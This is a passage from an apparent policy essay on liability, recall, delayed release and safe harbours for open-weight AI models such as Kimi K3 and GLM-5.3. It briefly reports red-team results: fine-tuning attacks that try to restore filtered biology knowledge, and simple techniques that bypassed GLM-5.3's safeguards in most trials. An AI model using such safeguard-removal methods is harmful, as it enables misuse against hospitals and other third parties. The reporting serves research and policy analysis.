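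For Kimi K3, a restriction could require Moonshot to stop selling access in Europe and take down its own download pages. A recall could require it to ask known recipients to delete their copies, and to stop large hosts from serving the model where its contracts allow. Article 93 applies to providers, so it would not by itself require Hugging Face or a private user to do anything.

The Commission can also request measures to reduce a systemic risk in the EU if its own evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about that risk. This power may be more useful once weights are public. It could plausibly cover warnings, help for defenders and work on fixes, though the Act doesn't list them. Before making any request, the Commission may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding.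 A developer could agree to a detailed response plan this way.

Some dangerous models may fall outside the strictest rules. Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk, typically by limiting who can use the model. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) examines ESM3, a biology model that could make weapons easier to develop, and concludes that current rules don't seem to allow it to be classified as such a model.

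Restriction would be far more effective while a company is selling access to a model but hasn't yet published the weights. For Kimi K3, that period lasted 11 days. The Commission would have to test the model, decide and act within that time, which seems unlikely unless the provider had given it access earlier.

### California's shutdown duty

California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ operations, along with some derivatives. Before training began, the developer would have had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly. Under the final text, this meant stopping the training and only those copies of the model and its derivatives that the developer controlled.

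Under the final wording, a developer would not have had to shut down copies controlled by others. Some critics had read an early draft as requiring this, which would have made open release of a covered model effectively illegal. The final wording removed a duty developers could not have met, but it also meant that the shutdown duty covered less of the danger once a developer had published the model's weights.

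SB 1047 dealt with the remaining risk mainly before release. It would have required developers to take reasonable care to build in safeguards against critical harm, including harm from derivatives, and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. Companies renting out very large amounts of computing power would also have had to be able to shut down the machines a customer was using to train or run models. That duty applied only to customers renting enough power to train a covered model, so it would have missed most people running an open model. California's later law, SB 53, has no shutdown duty.

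### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Few remedies work once the weights are released, so much of the repair has to happen before anyone can download them. AISI has warned that the growing hacking ability of open models creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", as The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports. One way to reduce that risk before release is to keep a model from learning the dangerous material.

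In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this with biology by training several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove text relevant to biological weapons. A program searched each document for terms from a list. One version of the filter removed every document that contained at least two of the terms, which was 8% to 9% of the total. Another used a small AI model to recheck some of the flagged documents and restore the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used in training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

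The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material, but the models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. Previous safeguards, which were added after the main training, typically fail within a few hundred steps. Ordinary retraining on unrelated text didn't give the models the missing knowledge either, so a business that adapted such a model wouldn't undo the protection by accident.

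The attack took about 17 hours on two advanced chips, which would cost roughly $100 to rent at $3 per chip per hour. A determined attacker could afford many times that. O'Brien and colleagues think finding good training material may be the greater obstacle. Their harmless substitute material and tests cost over $200,000 to prepare, and real weapons data should be harder to get.

Filtering also fails if the user gives the model the missing information. The filtered models did well on questions when given a passage containing the answer, which a model could also find by searching the web. Adding circuit breaking, a safeguard that disrupts the model's internal processing of dangerous subjects, helped with this, but no combination of safeguards withstood further training and supplied passages together. The tests used small models and multiple-choice questions, so they don't show how well filtering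 would work on a much larger model that can plan experiments.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot has since tried a similar approach to limit hacking ability in a model of about 3 trillion weights. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (Baptista, 2026) reports that the company removed cyber-related material from both the training text and the practice tasks but kept general coding skills. Moonshot said it did not want to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

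Moonshot compared the released model with a similar version trained without these cuts, using an in-house test of finding and exploiting real software flaws. The table gives the scores reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
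| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19% of tasks. But they removed only 9.5 of the 57.2 percentage points it would otherwise have gained over Kimi K3, or about a sixth. The released model still solves more than twice as many tasks as its predecessor.

Hacking is probably harder to filter out than biology because it relies heavily on ordinary programming. O'Brien and colleagues suspect filtering works best on precise facts found in a small part of the training data. Moonshot also built K3.1 Pro by training Kimi K3 further, so the filtering may not have removed what Kimi K3 had already learned. The scores don't show how easily someone could restore the missing skill.

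Moonshot kept K3.1 Pro below the best open model on its own test, which supports its claim that it wasn't extending the frontier. But that standard, like marginal risk, depends on a shifting baseline.

### The staged release of GLM-5.3

Z.AI relied more on delay, launching GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but holding back the weights for two weeks. The company had trained the model to find flaws, but wrote on its download page that hacking ability had "developed faster than we expected". On one set of 869 attack tasks, GLM-5.3 solved 130 within six hours, compared with 39 for GLM-5.2, though the two share a base model. A developer that can be surprised like this needs time to test a finished model before publishing it.

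According to Axios, security partners tested the model in controlled environments before the weights came out. 杨 (2026), in *智谱发布 GLM-5.3*, reports that Z.AI wanted to limit the model's potential for attack as far as possible while keeping its value for defence. But subscribers to the company's coding service could also use the model from the first day, so criminals may not have had to wait for the weights, although until then they had to use a service that Z.AI could monitor.

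ChinaTechNews' *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reports a Concordia AI researcher as saying that Z.AI was, to their knowledge, the first Chinese laboratory to publicly give safety as a reason for delaying open weights. Concordia AI later wrote its risk framework with Z.AI, so it isn't a detached observer. IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026) explains that Z.AI also added a licence condition requiring organisations with annual revenue above $10 billion to undergo a security review before offering the model to others as a service. The condition applies to the largest cloud companies, but not to people who download a copy for a cyberattack.

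*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes Z.AI's measures as temporary guardrails, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic make organisations register to use their most capable hacking models. The hardening had little lasting effect. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to bypass GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but the same techniques failed against Anthropic's own protected models. Anthropic competes with Z.AI and so has an interest in this result, but it would be surprising if two weeks' work had produced safeguards that users couldn't remove.

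Fixes that other companies made to their software during those two weeks would last, but two weeks is very little time to make them. Security researchers who report a flaw commonly give the maker 90 days to fix it before they publish the details. Anthropic's restricted release gave defenders more time. Less than five months passed between its announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of GLM-5.3's weights, which is within AISI's estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag. Defenders can use this lag before every new open model if developers of closed models share what their models find.

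### What an order could sensibly require

A regulator could order a developer to pay for defence and set the amount by how much harm the money is likely to prevent. Suppose a released model creates a 1% chance of the $20 billion attack in the running example, an expected loss of $200 million. A programme that cut that chance by a quarter would be worth up to $50 million, or 1% of what the developer is worth. The estimate would be rough, but the developer could comply with the order. The regulator should measure compliance by the fixes installed in hospitals and power companies, because a developer that only had to report flaws could meet its target just by running automatic scans. If the developer had gone bankrupt, a shared fund could pay.

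A response plan would cost much less. American law requires oil tankers to have one for the worst spill they could cause, with clean-up crews and equipment already under contract. Nobody expects to recover all the oil. After the Deepwater Horizon disaster in 2010, ships skimmed only about 3% of the spilled oil from the sea. An AI developer's plan could name the staff on call, the contacts at each large host and cyber agency, and the people with authority to request a takedown. Z.AI's 37 compressed versions show why the developer should also keep a current list of derivatives. The regulator could test the plan with a drill before release, because a plan nobody has practised is likely to fail.

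A mandatory delay is the easiest of these orders to enforce, since the developer either has published the weights or hasn't. It is useful only if defenders can use the model in the meantime and software makers act on what the defenders find. A delay of 90 days would match the usual deadline for fixing software flaws, and the regulator could shorten it if equally capable open models were already available. *Beyond the Binary* would go further by allowing a release only when there is credible evidence that the risks can be effectively reduced. For models with strong hacking skills, that condition could turn a delay into a permanent ban, because no known safeguard lasts after release. A fixed maximum would avoid this, but some models would then be released while still dangerous.

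Export rules may give China a form of control over models before their release. Baptista reports that draft rules would ban exports of technology for generating malware with AI and restrict tools that use AI to find flaws. If Beijing treated publishing weights as an export, developers such as Moonshot and Z.AI might have to change some models or keep them closed.

After the $20 billion attack, four years into the model's life, a delay would not help and the staff named in the plan might have left. A court or regulator could still order the developer to help the hospital and similar organisations close the weaknesses the attackers used. That would cost far less than compensating everyone who lost money, and it would protect the hospital the next time someone ran a copy.

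## Time limits, safe harbours and the effect on open release

People may still be running today's models in 20 years. A developer liable for every copy until the last one disappeared could never tell an insurer that the risk was over. Leaking waste, old aircraft and buried carbon dioxide raise similar problems, and lawmakers have found several ways to end a company's liability for them, all of which leave somebody else to bear the later losses.

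### Deadlines that run from discovery or from sale

A limitation period is a deadline for suing. When an injury takes years to appear, the period usually starts when the victim discovers the injury or should have discovered it. The defendant only has to wait for the deadline to pass, but it can't know how long that will take, because an injury nobody has noticed yet may still lead to a lawsuit.

A statute of repose sets a fixed date after which the defendant can't be sued. The period starts when the defendant does something, such as selling a product, and can end before anyone is hurt. In *CTS v. Waldburger* (2014), an electronics company had sold its factory site in Asheville, North Carolina, in 1987. Neighbours learned in 2009 that their well water was contaminated, and sued in 2011. Federal law delays the start of state limitation periods until victims of pollution know the cause, but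 the US Supreme Court held that it doesn't delay statutes of repose. North Carolina's ten-year repose period had ended in 1997, so the neighbours had lost their claim before they learned of the contamination.

Congress gave makers of small aircraft a cut-off of this kind in 1994. Annual deliveries had fallen from almost 18,000 in 1978 to under 1,000, and manufacturers blamed lawsuits over planes that were decades old. The General Aviation Revitalization Act bars most claims against the manufacturer once a plane is 18 years old, though a new part starts its own 18-year period. A manufacturer loses the protection if it hid safety information from the regulator. Cessna, which had stopped making small piston-engined planes in 1986, started again after the Act passed. The economy was also growing, so the Act may not have been the only cause.

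The economists Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok found that accidents became less likely once a plane passed 18 years and its owners and pilots could no longer sue the manufacturer. They seem to have taken more care as a result. A hospital attacked with an old AI model never chose to use the model, so it is more like a person on the ground when a plane crashes, and Congress let those people go on suing after 18 years. On its more likely reading, the ARCH Act's five-year clause would end strict liability to third parties like the hospital too.

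### Settling the bill or handing over the site

A polluter can also limit its future liability through a Superfund settlement, in which it pays toward the cleanup or does the work itself. In return, the government promises not to sue it again over the same contamination, and the settlement protects it from contribution claims by other polluters. But the promise normally includes a "reopener", which lets the government sue again if it finds contamination that was unknown at the time of the settlement.

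Companies that sent very little waste can often pay extra for a more final release from liability. For example, a company whose share of the expected bill is $150,000 might pay $300,000, with the second half covering the risk that the clean-up costs more than planned. If the settlement turns out to be too low, polluters that didn't settle may have to pay the difference.

This works because the government is the main creditor and the site is known. An AI developer could settle with a regulator over the cost of emergency help, but it couldn't settle with a hospital that nobody has attacked yet. Only a legislature could take away that hospital's future claim.

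The EU goes further for carbon dioxide stored underground. Under a 2009 directive, the operator of a closed storage site can transfer its responsibility to the state if it has sealed the site and removed its equipment, and if all the available evidence indicates that the gas will stay completely and permanently contained. At least 20 years must normally have passed since closure, and the operator must pay a contribution that covers at least the expected cost of 30 years' monitoring.

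The state then takes over monitoring and any repairs. It can still recover its costs from the former operator if the operator's negligence or concealment of information caused the problem. National law still governs claims by injured neighbours. Large-scale storage in Europe is too new to have tested the handover.

An open-weight developer could pay a contribution and give the state its records, but it could never meet the main condition of showing that the danger had ended, because the weights are meant to spread. If the state took over liability without that evidence, it would be subsidising the release.

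### How Superfund slowed lending and reuse

Because Superfund holds a site's present owner liable, someone who bought an old factory could face a cleanup bill larger than the purchase price. Banks also had reason to worry, because in *United States v. Fleet Factors* (1990) the Eleventh Circuit said that a lender could be liable if it was involved enough in a borrower's finances that it could influence how the borrower handled waste. In a survey by the American Bankers Association, which was lobbying for relief, more than 60% of community banks said they had refused loans because of possible environmental liability, and nearly half said they had stopped lending to some kinds of business.

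EPA tried to protect lenders with a rule in 1992, but a court struck it down. Congress then changed the statute in 1996. A lender is now protected from liability unless it actually takes part in managing the site, and it keeps that protection after foreclosing on a contaminated property if it tries to resell the property as soon as is commercially reasonable.

A 2002 law extended protection to people who knowingly buy contaminated land. The buyer must investigate the site before the purchase, have no ties to the polluter, take reasonable steps to stop any continuing leak and cooperate with the clean-up. If the government pays for the clean-up, it can claim part of the increase in the site's value. Courts enforce these conditions. In 2013 the Fourth Circuit refused protection to a developer in Charleston that had failed to clean out and fill old sumps on its land.

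The best evidence on liability and reuse comes from differences between state laws. In *Environmental Liability and Redevelopment of Old Industrial Land* (2010), the economist Hilary Sigman found that joint and several liability lowered industrial land prices and raised vacancy rates in central cities. Strict liability had no detectable effect on either. This suggests that investors will accept paying for a site's pollution regardless of fault, but are deterred by the risk of paying other companies' shares.

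Evidence that the relief worked is weaker. Haninger, Ma and Timmins found that house prices near brownfields rose by 5% to 11.5% after clean-ups that federal grants helped pay for. But the 2002 law combined grants with protection from liability, so the result doesn't separate the effect of the protection from that of the grants. The 1996 law is hard to assess because it applied to the whole country at once, leaving no unaffected banks for comparison.

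Sigman's result matters for the ARCH Act, which combines strict liability with joint and several liability. Lawmakers who wanted to deter fewer releases could keep strict liability and limit joint and several liability, though victims would then lose money whenever a modifier disappeared.

Congress gave brownfield relief to people who had not caused the pollution, so it is a poor precedent for protecting a model's original developer and a better one for protecting a host. A cloud company that runs an old open model, screens its customers and keeps logs makes the model safer than it would be on a private machine. The law could protect such a company for as long as it kept up those precautions.

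### Whether lasting liability would end open release

An open-weight developer can't charge for the risk of lawsuits or change copies already downloaded when new dangers appear. De Gregorio (2025), in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs*, argues that broad liability standards therefore burden open developers disproportionately and implicitly favour closed models. If the liability also has no end date, an insurer may refuse to cover it at any price. The developer would then have to keep the model closed or risk being bankrupted by what strangers do with it.

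The best-known critics of AI rules in 2026 have mostly argued about safety regulation and restrictions on open models, rather than liability for released models. David Sacks, an investor who has advised the Trump administration on AI, accused Anthropic's chief executive of wanting a "DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, replies that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, defended open models in his first post on X, on 24 July. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans* reports that officials were then considering sanctions on Chinese developers and a ban on American cloud companies dealing with them. The industry letter of 27 July also opposed restrictions.

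Unlike a ban, which stops every release it covers, liability stops only those whose expected cost to the developer exceeds the benefit. The critics' arguments therefore apply to liability only if it is so large or so uncertain that nobody would risk a release. Commercial interests also affect both sides. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models, and OpenAI and Anthropic compete with those models. A former Commerce Department official quoted by The Decoder called the dispute a "cage fight over the future of the AI industry" and thought it was mostly about money.

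Supporters of liability answer that a free download can still harm people who never wanted it. Developers also gain from openness. A product director at Z.AI, quoted in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026), said it was necessary to be open "for people to use our models". Atkinson disputes the claim that open models break up the power of large companies, pointing out that Alibaba, Google and Meta publish them.

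But open release also benefits people other than the developer. Uren reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events from a break-in to its systems in hours instead of days. If liability had stopped Z.AI from releasing the model, Hugging Face would have lost that benefit.

Supporters also say that thresholds can spare small developers. Illinois's SB 315 covers companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in Congress in July 2026, defines a "large" developer as one that, over three years, had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. Obernolte's office says in a statement that this lets smaller innovators build technology instead of dealing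 with red tape.

These thresholds determine which developers must publish safety plans and undergo audits. A liability law that copied them would not cover a developer that spent $3 billion on its models but earned only $40 million because it gave them away. A test based on spending alone would cover that developer and still exempt nearly every university laboratory.

Nobody yet has good evidence on how liability affects open release. The EU's new product liability directive offers a test, because it covers commercial releases from 9 December 2026 but exempts non-commercial ones. Researchers could compare how often each group publishes weights before and after that date, and whether commercial developers delay releases in Europe. They should also check whether developers respond by removing dangerous abilities, since safer releases would count in favour of liability. The test is limited because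 the directive doesn't compensate companies for their losses, so a developer's exposure is fairly small.

Insurance quotes would provide evidence sooner. If insurers offered five years' cover for a release at a price developers could afford, the claim that nobody can price the risk would be wrong. If they refused even with a fixed end date and a cap on total liability, the opponents would have a strong case. Either way, lawmakers would need to know how much harm open models add, because a law that stops many releases may be worthwhile if it prevents enough damage.

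### Illinois SB 3444 and other safe harbours

A safe harbour protects a company from liability if it meets certain conditions. The broadest recent proposal for AI was SB 3444, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), which OpenAI supported in the spring of 2026. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations or at a computing cost above $100 million. A developer would not be liable for "critical harms" unless it had caused them intentionally or recklessly. In return, it had to publish a safety protocol, follow it before release, and publish a report on the model's risks.

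Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of property damage. It had to involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model that acted without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. Oddly, victims of a model acting alone could have sued for negligence as usual if it destroyed $900 million of property, but if it destroyed $1.1 billion, they could have collected nothing from a merely careless developer that had met the conditions.

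If criminals directed the model throughout the $20 billion attack in the running example, the shield would not apply, because humans would have been in control. The developer would therefore want to prove that its model had acted on its own, and the victims would want to prove that criminals had directed it.

The conditions were also easier for open developers to meet. Only a company that deployed the model itself had to describe in its safety protocol how it would monitor for harm. A developer that just published weights could leave this out and still get the full protection.

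Anthropic called SB 3444 a "get-out-of-jail-free card", according to *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* (Munis, 2026). Anat Lior told Munis that intent or recklessness was not a common standard for highly dangerous activities and would be very hard to prove. In May, OpenAI told the Illinois Senate that it did not support the liability shield and had backed the bill for other reasons. Miller (2026) reproduces the testimony in *It’s just a bill* and notes that both companies endorsed SB 315 instead. The Senate sent SB 3444 back to its Assignments committee on 22 May, the last action listed on the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) page. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July.

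Atkinson's proposed research exemption is much narrower and would protect a university laboratory but not Moonshot. But a criminal can use the laboratory's weights as easily as anyone else's, so the protection should depend on what the model can do as well as why the laboratory published it. De Gregorio would offer protection, or tax credits and grants, to developers that follow good practice in testing, documentation and release.

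| Safe harbour | What the developer must do | What victims could lose |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 3444 | Publish and follow a safety protocol, and publish a risk report | Negligence claims for the largest harms |
| Atkinson's proposal | Do genuine non-commercial research under strict criteria | Claims over research releases |
| De Gregorio's proposal | Follow good practice in testing, documentation and release | Not specified |

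A safe harbour based on documents costs little to run, but it protects victims only if the documents lead to safer decisions. SB 3444 required the developer to set thresholds for serious risk and describe what it "may" do if a model crossed them. A developer could cross its own threshold, release the weights anyway and argue that it had followed its protocol. For open weights, the safe harbour should depend on something that still matters after release, such as passing an independent test of the model with its safeguards removed.

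### Federal bills that would override state law

Most liability law is state law, which Congress can override, or pre-empt. According to an analysis published by the Senate Commerce Committee, an earlier proposal to stop states from "regulating" AI would also have blocked wrongful-death claims, because the Supreme Court sometimes treats court-made liability rules as regulation. An override can therefore block a victim's claim even if it doesn't mention lawsuits.

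Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Obernolte and Trahan circulated a draft in June 2026 that would have overridden some state AI laws for three years. LawAI called it the best attempt so far at a federal framework, but said Congress should not pass it without a narrower override. The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), is narrower. It would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in three areas, all connected with catastrophic risk: public disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the laws the bill targets.

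The bill preserves generally applicable laws that don't target AI developers, so ordinary negligence and product liability claims should survive. A state version of the ARCH Act would be less secure because it does target AI developers. It would probably survive too, since it would require developers to pay for damage, not to disclose, audit or report. But a developer would probably challenge it, and a sentence in the federal bill preserving state liability laws would avoid years of argument.

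The FRONTIER Act does limit whom victims can sue. It would require the largest developers to hire licensed auditors to assess their models, and those auditors would be immune from claims over a catastrophe involving a model they had assessed. The only exception is for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which victims would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. If an auditor carelessly approved the model in the running example, the hospital could not make it pay for the wrecked generators. The immunity might persuade more firms to become auditors, and the government could revoke a careless auditor's licence, but neither would compensate the hospital.

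The bill also treats publishing a model's weights as a substantial modification of the model. A developer that had been selling access would therefore need to publish a new risk report before or at release, and victims could cite that report in court.

Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October, would override state laws in broadly the same three areas. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reports that the draft was also written to stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. The federal government could still block a model by persuading a federal court that the risk was foreseeable and imminent, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

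As they describe it, the draft would not bar claims for damages. But for open weights, a court order is useful only before release. If hospitals learned that a developer was about to publish a dangerous model, they could not ask a state court to stop it on those grounds. They would have to wait until someone attacked them and then sue for money. After criticism from safety advocates, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the wording on state law was "not precise enough" and would change. In a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he added that the draft left out some things the company would like to see in law.

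Other proposals leave liability unchanged or extend it. Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted* suggests a three-year freeze on new state AI laws about subjects such as pricing and mental health, but would let courts apply the common law to AI as they do to any other technology. In October a House Democrat released a draft intended to make it easier to sue AI developers for damages, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

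### How long the liability should last

Newer models overtake older ones quickly. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is much better at hacking than Kimi K3, only 100 days after it published K3's. An attacker with enough hardware would now choose K3.1 Pro, so K3's marginal risk has probably fallen sharply even though copies of it still work.

How much victims lose from a time limit depends on how fast that risk fades. The table gives the share of a release's total added harm that would come after the cut-off, assuming the risk halves at regular intervals.

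| Added risk halves every | Cut-off at 2 years | Cut-off at 5 years | Cut-off at 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 6% | 0.1% | Almost none |
| Year | 25% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 3 years | 63% | 31% | 10% |

If the risk halves every year, a five-year limit gives the developer an end date and prevents victims from claiming for only about 3% of the expected harm. If the risk halves every three years, that share rises to nearly a third.

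Insurers can price liability that ends on a fixed date. If lawmakers instead ended liability whenever an equally capable open model appeared, companies would free one another from liability by releasing similar models, as they would with a shrinking release bond.

The limit should apply to the date of the attack, and a separate deadline for suing should run from the date the attack is discovered. Attackers can hide in a network for months, and a hospital shouldn't lose its claim because they went undetected. The aircraft law's exception for concealment is also worth copying, so that a developer that hid alarming test results could not rely on the limit.

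The time limit should start when the developer stops distributing the weights. If Moonshot kept Kimi K3 on its download page until 2030, a five-year limit would end in 2035. This rule would give developers a reason to retire old models. Researchers who need those models to repeat earlier experiments could get them from an archive that checked their identity.

A five-year limit seems reasonable for hacking, where models improve quickly and software makers keep fixing the flaws that older models can exploit. Biology may need a longer limit, because if developers start filtering dangerous material out of their training data, an old, unfiltered one could remain the most useful model for making a weapon long after newer models are better at everything else.
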